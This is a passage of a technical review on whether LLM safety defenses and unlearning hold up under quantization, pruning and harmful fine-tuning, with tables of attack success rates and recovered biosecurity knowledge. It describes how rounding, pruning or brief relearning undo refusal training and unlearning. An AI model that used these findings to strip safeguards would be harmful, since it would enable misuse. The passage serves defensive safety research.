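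But rescaling whole matrices is a counterexample. In round-to-nearest, the step size Δ is proportional to the largest weight that shares it. If a defender divides every weight in the key matrix by 8, Δ also becomes eight times smaller and every stored integer stays the same. The curvature for those weights rises by a factor of 64, while the squared rounding error falls by a factor of 64. The query matrix changes in the opposite way, and the quantized model gives exactly the same answers as it would have without the rescaling. (This ignores tiny errors in storing the scales.)

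Pruning can behave differently, depending on the method. Wanda compares the weights that feed a single output, so multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which ones it removes. But magnitude pruning with one threshold for the whole model would remove far more weights from the matrix whose weights the defender had scaled down.

Uneven rescaling is more dangerous. Take the four weights from the first quantization example, 0.80, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04, with inputs of 1, 1, 10 and 2. Multiply the first weight by 8 and divide its input by 8. This is the operation that AWQ uses, but here it makes rounding worse:

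| | Δ | Weights after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, either version | – | – | 1.59 |
| Original weights, 4-bit | 0.10 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | 1.40 |
| First weight multiplied by 8, 4-bit | 0.80 | 5.60, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |

The larger weight makes the quantization grid so coarse that the other three round to zero. A defense that rescaled weights this way would leave the full-precision model's outputs unchanged but ruin its 4-bit copy. AWQ might repair some of the damage, since it searches for scaling factors that reduce the error.

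A defense can also raise curvature through training, which changes the model itself. A rough calculation shows how much this might cost. Suppose an attacker uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. To make training diverge, some direction needs a curvature above 2 / (2 × 10⁻⁵), or 100,000. By the earlier estimate, 4-bit rounding moves a model with 7 billion weights by a distance of about 150. If the error is random, its average squared length in any one direction is 150² / 7 billion, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. One direction with a curvature of 100,000 then raises the loss by

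½ × 100,000 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.16.

Ten such directions would raise it by 1.6, which would be very damaging. So a defense could block this attacker with only modest damage if it used one very sharp direction, but not if it used many. These figures are only illustrative, because attackers often use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

The effect also depends on which loss becomes sharper. If only the loss on harmful answers does, random rounding errors tend to raise that loss, making harmful answers less likely. If the loss on refusals also becomes sharper, safety suffers, and if the loss on ordinary text does, ability suffers. BECON makes the harmful loss more unevenly curved, yet has a larger safety margin than Booster under random weight changes, which is weak evidence against a general conflict.

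The conflict exists for some designs but not for others. High curvature alone isn't enough to tell whether a defended model will quantize badly, because the rounding error may have shrunk along with the weights. A developer should compare the 4-bit copies directly.

### What to expect from a compressed TAR model

The best reason to expect TAR to help under compression is that its simulated attacks are long. At each step, AdamW usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate. If the simulated attacker used AdamW with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, as several of the test attacks did, 64 steps would move a weight by at most about 0.0013. If the steps pointed in random directions, they would move it by about 0.00016. The earlier estimate for 4-bit rounding was 0.0018 per weight, so TAR's simulated changes might be between 10% and 70% as large as those from rounding. Booster's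 simulated step is far shorter.

TAR also measures safety after the weights have changed, which is when it matters for a compressed model. Its training procedure would need few changes to cover quantization. A developer could add rounding to the simulated attacks, so that w + d was sometimes the 4-bit copy. Treating d as a constant is already a standard way to train models for quantization.

However, TAR currently trains only on changes caused by fine-tuning, and rounding moves the weights in other directions. The exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues observed are also a concern, but they don't prove that TAR would quantize badly. The attacker's first steps follow those gradients, whereas a random rounding error moves the weights very little in any given direction. Rounding would do a lot of damage only if TAR had made the loss sharp in many directions.

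I expect a 4-bit copy of the refusal version to lose about as much safety as the ordinary model does, because TAR had only a modest effect on refusals even against the fine-tuning it trained for. The biosecurity version is harder to predict. The knowledge is still there, and a new prompt format brought some of it back in the earlier model, so rounding the weights might do the same.

The original TAR experiments, the repeated attacks and TamperBench did not test compression. To test its effect, researchers would need to quantize the released biosecurity model, the original Llama model and a version with ordinary unlearning to the same format, then give all three the WMDP questions in more than one prompt format. A score near 25% could mean that the safeguard survived or that quantization broke the model, so they would also need a general knowledge test. They should measure refusals separately,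 since this TAR model already answers some harmful requests that the original refuses.

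## Methods tested against both fine-tuning and quantization

Work on unlearning comes closest to answering this question directly. Researchers quantized one copy of each unlearned model to 4 bits, fine-tuned another on the forgotten material, and measured how much of that material returned in each case. Training that lowers the loss over a neighborhood of weights often helped in both tests. Training that uses only the sign of each gradient helped against quantization but only occasionally against fine-tuning, so the two kinds of robustness partly overlap. There is less evidence on refusals. The one study that quantized specially trained chat models did not test fine-tuning, and ordinary extra safety training accounts for most of the improvement it found.

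### How compression brings back forgotten knowledge

Most unlearning methods balance a forget loss, which makes the unwanted text less probable, against a retain loss, which preserves everything else. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods, two of them without a retain loss, on the MUSE benchmark. Models in this benchmark first learn the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC articles, then have to forget them. Testers give a model the start of a passage and score from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matches the original.

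Before unlearning, the Harry Potter model scored 99.8 at full precision and 85.3 after plain 4-bit rounding. One unlearning method cut the full-precision score to 13.0, but the unlearned model scored 75.6 at 4 bits, or 89% of the original model's 4-bit score. On average, methods with a retain loss left 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits did not undo the unlearning, but at 4 bits GPTQ and AWQ preserved it no better than plain rounding did.

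Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding erases small edits. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, so most weights round to the same values as before. This can't fully explain the result, because small changes survive rounding on average, as the panda experiment showed. But the quantized models did move back toward the original. In the same example, the score on material the model was meant to keep rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Random damage alone would be unlikely to restore useful knowledge. Perhaps the forgetting depended on a delicate pattern of changes, and rounding noise disrupted it enough for the original behavior to return.

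Under either explanation, larger weight changes should survive quantization better, and they did. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients for the forgetting objective. The 4-bit score in the example then fell from 75.6 to 16.4. However, this approach can make the model worse in other ways. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 35.1% to 0.2%.

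A small independent replication used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and added magnitude pruning. It compared RMU, GradDiff, which raises the loss on the answers to be forgotten while training on the rest, and SimNPO, which treats the answers to be forgotten as the rejected option in preference training. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for a model never trained on these authors.

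| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |

Removing a fifth of the weights restored nearly everything that GradDiff and RMU had suppressed. The GradDiff model's overall score on other questions also rose, from 0.465 to 0.637, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the recovery.

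SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU, which is consistent with its better results at 4 bits. The replication also found that, in one set of GradDiff's weight matrices, 76% of the most-changed weights were among the smallest tenth, which magnitude pruning removes first. This helps explain why GradDiff is so fragile but not how the methods rank, because SimNPO's changes were more concentrated in small weights than RMU's, yet SimNPO held up much better at 20% pruning. The size of the change may matter more than its location. The test seems to have used one trained model per method, so I wouldn't rely on the smaller differences.

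### Sharpness-aware unlearning

The same weakness appears under relearning, where fine-tuning on a few dozen forgotten examples can bring the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to prevent this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which researchers originally developed to help models generalize. It solves

min over w of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ρ of F(w + d) + λR(w) ],

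where F is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and R is the retain loss. The worst perturbation d is the one that makes the model remember most. To first order, it points along the gradient of F, so each training step moves the weights by ρ∇F/‖∇F‖, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This amounts to minimizing

F(w) + ρ‖∇F(w)‖.

Vaccine uses the same construction with shifts in the activations. SAM shifts the weights, as Booster does, but it protects the loss that training minimizes, while Booster limits how fast the harmful loss can fall.

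Fan and colleagues added SAM and four related techniques to NPO (negative preference optimization), a common unlearning method. They unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and then fine-tuned it on some of the text it had been trained to forget. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Training | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
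|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| + SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| + randomized smoothing | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| + gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| + curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 48% | 57% |
| + weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% |

All five techniques slowed relearning, and SAM worked best. But most of the advantage was gone with 60 examples. The gradient penalty is SAM's first-order approximation, yet it did clearly worse than SAM after three passes, so the approximation seems to leave out something important. SAM and randomized smoothing also resisted optimized jailbreak prompts, which recovered a lot of knowledge from the plain NPO model.

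SAM's perturbation had a length of 0.01, while the earlier estimate for 4-bit rounding was roughly 150. Increasing the length of SAM's perturbation to 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. If SAM helps at 4 bits, it must be because training against a tiny step in the worst direction also flattens the loss much farther from the trained weights.

The later *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found no benefit from SAM even against relearning. It stopped every method once the model's predictions on ordinary text had drifted by a small, fixed amount. After relearning, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the correct biosecurity answers a probability of 15.6% with SAM and 14.8% with plain NPO, compared with 16.8% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. The limit was so tight that NPO had removed very little knowledge, which left SAM little to protect. Still, the result suggests that SAM's benefit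 depends on how much damage to the model a developer will accept.

### Why zeroth-order optimization smooths the loss

Ordinary training works backward through the network to compute an exact gradient. Zeroth-order optimization only runs the model forward and estimates the gradient from the loss on either side of the current weights. For a single weight at 1 with loss w², steps of 0.1 up and down give losses of 1.21 and 0.81, so the estimate is 0.40/0.2 = 2, which equals the true slope. In a model with billions of weights, measuring the slope along one random direction gives almost no information about the other directions, so the estimates become very noisy.

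The smoothing comes from measuring the loss around the current weights instead of at them. On average, the steps follow the gradient of

L_β(w) = average of L(w + βv) over random v ≈ L(w) + ½β² × trace(H),

where each entry of v is a standard normal random number. Minimizing this average penalizes the trace, the same quantity that determines the expected damage from a random rounding error.

Suppose the loss for one weight has two valleys, a narrow one with a minimum of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a wide one with a minimum of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its minimum is lower. Averaged over shifts of 0.1 in either direction, however, the loss is ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 in the narrow valley and 0.105 in the wide one, so smoothed training favors the wide valley. Randomized smoothing targets the same kind of average but computes ordinary gradients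 at randomly shifted weights, which makes it less noisy.

Of the methods discussed so far, these two come closest to what protection from rounding should require, because their perturbations don't follow harmful gradients and can be large enough. In the refusal study discussed below, Liu and colleagues tried values of β from 0.0001 to 0.003 per weight, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 0.0018 for 4-bit rounding error.

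### The same models after quantization and relearning

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It kept the unlearning losses fixed and changed only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. It tested the models after 4-bit GPTQ quantization and, separately, after 100 steps of relearning.

The baseline was Adam, the usual optimizer. SignSGD and signAdam keep only the sign of each entry in the update, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. The other methods tested were SAM, randomized smoothing, zeroth-order optimization, and a hybrid that alternates between blocks of Adam steps and blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block.

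The next table gives MUSE's passage-copying scores before and after quantization. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Optimizer | Books, NPO | Books, GradDiff | News, NPO | News, GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 60.5 | 0.9 → 34.0 | 5.9 → 26.2 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 36.5 | 2.7 → 29.4 | 4.9 → 27.2 |
| signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 23.9 | 0.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 11.8 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 13.4 | 0 → 19.5 | 4.9 → 28.3 |
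| Randomized smoothing | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 0.6 | 5.0 → 29.5 | 4.9 → 25.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 12.3 → 11.5 | 21.3 → 17.3 | 21.3 → 16.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.2 → 19.0 |

With Adam and NPO, the quantized news model scored 34.0, almost the same as the quantized original model's 34.2, so by this measure quantization had undone the forgetting. SignAdam lowered the 4-bit score in all four settings. SignSGD, SAM and randomized smoothing helped in the book tests but gave little or no benefit in at least one of the news tests.

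Zeroth-order optimization was the only method whose score on the material to be forgotten never rose after quantization, but it had also forgotten less before quantization. It also left a weaker model. When it was used with NPO to unlearn the books, the model's score on material it was supposed to keep fell from 36.6 to 21.1 after quantization, so some of the apparent forgetting that remained at 4 bits was probably general damage to the model.

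The methods ranked differently under relearning, though Lang and colleagues present those results as graphs without exact scores. After 100 relearning steps, models trained with zeroth-order optimization had the least of the material they were meant to forget. Randomized smoothing did best among the methods that use ordinary gradients. SignSGD and signAdam beat Adam only occasionally, while the hybrid did much better than both Adam and SAM.

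signAdam helped less reliably against relearning than against rounding, which suggests that robustness to fine-tuning and robustness to quantization are separate properties. Lang and colleagues suggest that coarse gradients make training more tolerant of noise. A simpler possibility is that sign-based updates produce larger weight changes because they move every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Larger changes would survive rounding better, as in the earlier experiments, but an attacker following a gradient could still reverse them.

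Another test by Lang and colleagues is consistent with this. They mixed the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions and scored each mixture. Scores stayed stable across mixtures of the Adam and signAdam models, which suggests that both had settled in the same region of the loss landscape. Zeroth-order optimization had apparently reached a different region, because scores were not stable when its model was mixed with the Adam model.

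The hybrid's perfect scores on the books call for some caution. With NPO, the hybrid scored 23.5% on a science test and 28.4% on a common-sense test, down from the original model's 37.3% and 50.0%. Both tests had four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. But the Adam version was nearly as damaged, and the hybrid could still answer questions about the retained material. On the news articles, where the models kept most of their general ability, the hybrid's 4-bit score with NPO was only 8.4, compared with 34.0 for Adam. This is the best evidence here that one training method can help with both problems.

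But the hybrid's training differed in other ways. Lang and colleagues searched learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, five times the maximum for the others, and gave them up to 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate alone protects unlearning from rounding. To show that smoothing is responsible, a study would need to compare models whose weights had moved equally far.

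### Resistance to both without smoothing

Sondej and colleagues also tested quantization and relearning on the same models, using RepSelect, a method not designed to flatten the loss. RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the material to be forgotten, which brings out the unwanted behavior, and computes the unlearning gradients with the adapter in place. It then finds the 512 strongest directions in each gradient matrix and shrinks the update along them, so most of the remaining change is in the weaker directions. The unlearning was less robust without the adapter step, which simulates fine-tuning.

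Sondej and colleagues reason that strong directions carry concepts that hazardous and ordinary texts share, such as "virus", so changing them harms the model, and a fine-tuning attacker naturally changes them back. Among the directions they analyzed, the top 50 held 34% of an attacker's weight change and 33% to 41% of the change from older unlearning methods, but only about 6% of the change from RepSelect.

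For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the probability of the correct answer to biosecurity questions.

| Treatment | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Relearning on similar hazardous text | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

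RepSelect withstood everything tested here, and the model's score on a general knowledge test barely fell, from 64.0% to 63.8%. So a method can resist both fine-tuning and quantization without being designed to flatten the loss. RepSelect may have removed the knowledge more thoroughly, or made its changes where neither quantization nor fine-tuning easily reverses them.

NPO didn't collapse at 4 bits either, unlike on MUSE, although it had produced much less forgetting to begin with. The source of the knowledge may also matter, since MUSE and TOFU first insert the target knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas these biosecurity facts came from pretraining. Sondej and colleagues avoided both benchmarks because earlier work suggested that they overstate robustness to relearning. How insertion affects robustness to quantization is an open question.

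Pruning looks harder to withstand. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) added random noise during unlearning, which is meant to lower accuracy on biosecurity questions. Pruning raised the accuracy of an RMU model from 28.0% to 53.9% without the noise and from 30.5% to 50.0% with it. For a variant of RMU, accuracy after pruning was higher with the noise (57.3%) than without it (53.1%). The noise therefore gave no consistent protection, though the paper treats pruning as an attack, so its pruning method may be more destructive than ordinary compression.

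### Refusal and the effect of more safety training

The refusal study by Liu and colleagues tests quantization, weight noise and activation noise. With 4-bit weight quantization (W4A16), 100 more steps of ordinary safety training reduced the drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety score from 10.3 points to 2.3.

Those 100 steps may have helped by widening the margin of each refusal, although nothing in them prepared the model for weight changes. In the earlier example, where refusal led compliance by 55% to 45%, a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds was enough to reverse the order. At 90% to 10%, it takes a shift of 2.2, so the model tolerates a much larger rounding error even if the loss around its weights is no flatter.

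Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and TAR all include training that favors safe behavior. That training, rather than a method's specific defense mechanism, could explain any apparent protection under compression. Tests of all four therefore need a control model given equally many ordinary training steps.

Even the benefit of ordinary training is less certain than it looks. The safety loss from quantization was 8.0 points smaller after the extra training, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the test used 300 prompts. Quantization multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 2.2 before the extra training and by 1.4 after it, but under the same assumption those factors differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. A paired analysis of individual prompts might settle whether the training helped.

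Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing which layers their ten zeroth-order steps should update, including two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda.

| Steps after ordinary safety training | 16-bit | W4A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Zeroth-order, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Zeroth-order, layers sensitive to noise and rounding | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
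| Zeroth-order, layers chosen by SNIP | 7.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| Zeroth-order, layers chosen by Wanda | 7.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% |

The full-precision models are nearly indistinguishable, but at W4A16 their ASR ranges from 6.7% to 13.7%. This spread is weak evidence that the choice of layers matters much, because the ten steps on all layers hardly changed the model. Perplexity moved from 9.4069 to 9.4067, and under moderate weight noise all three safety scores stayed the same to four decimal places. Each step used eight random directions, so the ten steps covered at most 80 directions in a space of about 8 billion dimensions.

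The spread may instead come from the particular rounding error in each quantized copy. A tiny change in the weights pushes some of them across a rounding boundary, which changes the error. In Kaya's experiments, random errors of the same size changed one model's compliance by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points, enough to produce most of the differences in the table.

Liu and colleagues tested whether ten more steps of ordinary training would work as well as the zeroth-order steps. Averaged over three ways of judging replies, the attack success rate was lower with the zeroth-order steps under every kind of perturbation they compared. The number of steps therefore doesn't explain the difference, but they tested only one quantized copy of each model, so lucky rounding could still explain the result under quantization. They also prove that, if ordinary training has fully converged, one sufficiently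 small zeroth-order step reduces the expected rise in loss under random noise, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction.

The ASR of the second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, did not rise at W4A16, so these results can't show whether the method prevents a loss of safety at that precision. Quantization lowered the ASR from 29.7% to 27.7% in the released model, from 11.0% to 8.7% after ordinary safety training, and from 11.0% to 7.7% with the zeroth-order steps. At W4A4 the released model broke down completely, with a perplexity above 3,000. Its ASR was then 0% according to one judge, 72% according to another, and 100% by phrase matching.

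None of these models went through harmful fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether the versions that still refused harmful requests at 4 bits would also have refused them after such fine-tuning.

### How far unlearning results apply to refusal

Unlearning is a reasonable proxy for defenses added to a finished chat model, such as circuit breakers or the main version of RepNoise. Like these defenses, unlearning makes a small, late change that suppresses something the model can still do, and it must leave ordinary behavior alone. The unlearning experiments suggest that a low learning rate and strict protection of ordinary behavior could make such a defense fragile when the model is quantized to 4 bits.

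These results are less informative about Vaccine and Booster, whose main experiments started from a plain Llama 2 model and trained refusals from scratch. Quantization would have to undo all of that safety training, which took thousands of steps. Quantizing ordinary chat models to 4 bits usually lowers their refusal rate by only a few percentage points, a far smaller loss than that of the unlearned models in MUSE.

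Unlearning and refusal are also measured differently. An unlearning test measures whether a specific answer has become probable again, and that probability can rise gradually. A refusal often depends on the first few words of the reply, so a moderate change in probabilities may have no visible effect or may turn a refusal into full compliance. If quantization erases a defense against fine-tuning that was added late in training, the chat model still has its ordinary refusals, whereas erasing unlearning brings back the knowledge it was meant to remove.

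I would therefore generalize from the broad pattern but not from the specific numbers. Smoothing over random weight changes is the most promising way to get both kinds of robustness, and success against only relearning or only quantization is weak evidence of robustness to the other. Lang and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to safety alignment, but they did not test this.

### No comparison of several defenses after compression

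A limited search found no study that compresses models trained with several fine-tuning defenses and compares their refusals, although much of the groundwork exists. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench includes code for seven alignment-stage defenses, including Booster, T-Vaccine and TAR. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) applied RMU, RepNoise, circuit breakers and TAR to unlearning, so they can be compared on one task.

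Such a comparison would have to control for how each defense trains. In the unlearning experiments of *Model Tampering Attacks*, RMU, RepNoise and TAR updated the full weights, while circuit breakers used LoRA, so the weight changes that quantization has to preserve could differ in size and pattern for reasons unrelated to the defense. Implementations of the same defense can also differ. The original TAR simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning with AdamW, but a version in the T-Vaccine code simulates one step of plain gradient descent. If the two behaved differently at 4 bits, the longer simulated attack could be one reason.

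## What happens when a model is fine-tuned first and compressed afterwards

Companies that adapt an open model to their own work often fine-tune it and then quantize it to lower the cost of running it. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which by then combine the original safety training with the changes from fine-tuning. Ordinary quantization removes little of the harm from fine-tuning, although rounding can in principle erase a small harmful change as easily as a small protective one. The methods that remove more either target harmful behavior directly or compress only the changes from fine-tuning.

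### The order of the two steps

Suppose a quantizer's allowed values are 0.10 apart, a released weight is 0.12, and harmful fine-tuning moves it to 0.14. Both values round to 0.10, so quantizing after fine-tuning erases this change. QLoRA, a popular training method, instead quantizes the model first and then trains a 16-bit adapter on top, so the weight becomes 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the change survives in full. If w is the released weight, d is the change from fine-tuning, and Q is rounding, then fine-tuning first gives Q(w + d) and quantizing first gives Q(w) + d.

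Harmful fine-tuning also works well when the model is compressed first and fine-tuned afterwards. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples. The attack success rate started at 0.3%. It rose to 85.3% at 4 bits and 83.2% at 8 bits when the examples were harmful, and to 42.3% and 41.7% when they were harmless. Using harmful examples instead of harmless ones therefore raised the rate by about 42 points, while using 4 bits instead of 8 raised it by at most 2.1.

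When a model is fine-tuned first and then quantized, most of the harmful change survives on average, as protective changes do. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four chat models on 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama-2-7b-chat's average rose from 1.10 to 3.34 after fine-tuning, and was still 3.34 after GPTQ quantization and 3.35 after 8-bit quantization. In all their tests of this kind, neither method changed a score by more than 0.08. However, 4-bit quantization can weaken the effect of tampering. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered the success rates of three planted harmful behaviors by 1 to 9 percentage points.

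Unlearning was far more fragile in the MUSE experiments, where 4-bit rounding brought back most of the forgotten text. This may be because unlearning suppresses an ability the model still has, while harmful fine-tuning removes a suppression. If rounding noise mainly disrupts suppression, it would undo unlearning but leave harmful fine-tuning largely intact. None of the experiments covered here tests this explanation directly.

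### Compressing only the fine-tuning update

A provider that hosts thousands of customized models can save memory by storing the original model once, at full precision, and a compressed update for each customer. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a method called BitDelta, which replaces each matrix of updates D with

γ × sign(D),

where γ is one number for the whole matrix. It starts as the average size of the changes, and BitDelta then tunes it so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. If four weights changed by 0.030, −0.010, 0.002 and −0.006, their average size is 0.012, and the stored changes are 0.012, −0.012, 0.012 and −0.012.

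On the Llama models, this removed most of the harm that GPTQ had left in place:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | GPTQ on the whole model | 1-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-13b | 1.01 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 1.46 |
| Mistral-7b | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2-7b | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.92 |

It did little for Mistral, which was already fairly unsafe before fine-tuning, and the attack had barely affected Qwen. (The study also reports attack success rates, but some of them are too low to be consistent with its average scores.)

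A rough calculation suggests why the two kinds of compression differ. If the changes in a matrix follow a normal distribution, BitDelta's initial γ keeps about 64% of the update along its original direction and adds an error about half as long as the update. Ordinary 4-bit rounding kept more than 99% of the update in the panda experiment, but by the earlier estimate its error was about 26 times as long as the update. Shrinking the update toward a safe original model may therefore remove more harm than adding a much larger error in unrelated directions. This explanation is only partial, because tuning γ can reverse some of the shrinkage.

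Compressing the update also removes some of what the customer wanted. After fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7b's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 48.2% to 63.9%. With a 1-bit update it was 57.6%, about 60% of the gain. In the other experiment, almost none of the harmful change survived compression. Refusal may change only when an update passes some threshold, which a smaller update doesn't reach. Storing the update with two or three bits recovered most of the lost accuracy in Llama-2-13b, but attacks succeeded slightly more often.

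Later work has made update compression more accurate, which may weaken this side effect. *D-QRELO* (2026) found that earlier methods fail on models fine-tuned with large datasets, because more data produces larger updates. It stores a 1-bit version of the update and adds a low-rank correction that recovers finer detail. The correction doesn't separate useful detail from harmful detail, so it would probably preserve more of both. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) instead deletes a LoRA update only in the layers where the update has moved the model away from its safety training.

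### Panacea: a deliberate perturbation after fine-tuning

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned three models on data that was 10% harmful. One model had ordinary safety training, and the other two were defended with Vaccine and representation noising. The loss on harmful answers started at different levels but fell in all three models, and their harmful scores rose. The defended models learned more slowly but still picked up harmful behavior within a few steps.

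The researchers then tried adding random noise to the weights after fine-tuning. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score further but also lowered accuracy on the user's task, grade-school math. At the highest noise level, 0.1, accuracy was 0.7%, so some of the apparent safety recovery was probably general damage to the model. If the noise level is the typical change per weight, 4-bit rounding (about 0.0018 by the earlier estimate) is near the bottom of the tested range of 0.001 to 0.1.

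Panacea replaces the random noise with a perturbation ε that it optimizes during fine-tuning:

max over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of λ(h(w + ε) − h(w)) − g(w) ].

g is the loss on the user's data, h is the loss on a separate set of harmful answers, and λ balances the two. To first order, the best ε is a step of length ρ along the gradient of h, the same construction that SAM uses.

At each step, the software computes ε, measures the harmful gradient with and without it, and updates w to fit the user's data while increasing how much harm ε will remove. When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights and deploys the result.

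The gain h(w + ε) − h(w) is roughly ρ‖∇h‖, so Panacea rewards a large harmful gradient, which Booster penalizes.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues gave Llama2-7B ordinary safety training or one of three alignment-stage defenses, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of the math task. The last column averages accuracy over five proportions of harmful data, from 0% to 20%.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 10% | 20% | Average math accuracy |
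|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 27.5% | 45.8% | 67.0% | 15.8% |
| Vaccine | 15.6% | 25.4% | 55.2% | 13.6% |
| Representation noising | 22.2% | 32.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Booster | 21.0% | 42.3% | 69.3% | 17.3% |
| Antidote | 14.0% | 27.2% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Panacea | 9.9% | 20.1% | 34.8% | 16.2% |

Panacea had the lowest harmful scores with no loss of average accuracy, although Antidote nearly matched it with 20% harmful data. At that level, Booster's harmful score was 69.3%, which is surprising because it was 17.3% in its developers' own tests on grade-school math with the same share of harmful data. Booster's protection therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

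The perturbation accounts for nearly all of Panacea's benefit. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 44.3% before the provider added the perturbation and 20.1% afterwards. In Gemma2-9B, it fell from 39.6% to 10.7%. Panacea also helped when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the provider's, but the final score was higher. With 10% harmful data, it fell from 84.8% to 41.7%.

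Compression might weaken a Panacea model's safety because that safety depends on a short, late change to the weights, as it does in the unlearned models. If rounding disrupted its effect, the harmful score might climb back toward 44%.

### Pruning the weights that matter to harmful answers

*Antidote* (2024) calculates Wanda scores on harmful answers and removes the weights with the highest scores, whereas standard Wanda pruning removes those with the lowest. In tests on a sentiment task, *Antidote*'s method lowered Llama2-7B's average harmful score from 73.5% to 60.9% and its accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%.

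Identifying specifically harmful weights seems to contribute little to this benefit. Scoring the weights on harmless data instead raised the average harmful score only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Undefended models in the main tests scored 77% to 80% with the same shares of harmful data. Most of the benefit may therefore come from removing influential weights of any kind, which ordinary pruning tries to keep.

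One of the extra experiments comes closer than any other to testing an alignment-stage defense under pruning. It applied Antidote to models that had started with either ordinary safety training or Vaccine. These are average harmful scores after fine-tuning with 10%, 20% and 50% harmful data:

| | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| After fine-tuning and Antidote | 63.4% | 61.0% |

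Before pruning, Vaccine appeared not to help. After pruning, its model was slightly safer than the ordinary one, because its score had fallen by 20.2 points and the ordinary model's by 16.1. The difference is small and could reflect variation between training runs. It is also weak evidence about ordinary pruning, which removes different weights. But a test that stops after fine-tuning could miss an effect of the defense like this one.

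### Q-realign: using the quantizer to restore refusal

Q-realign, the repair method from Tan and colleagues, chooses a quantizer's settings both to restore refusal and to preserve the model's outputs. These settings include where to clip large weights.

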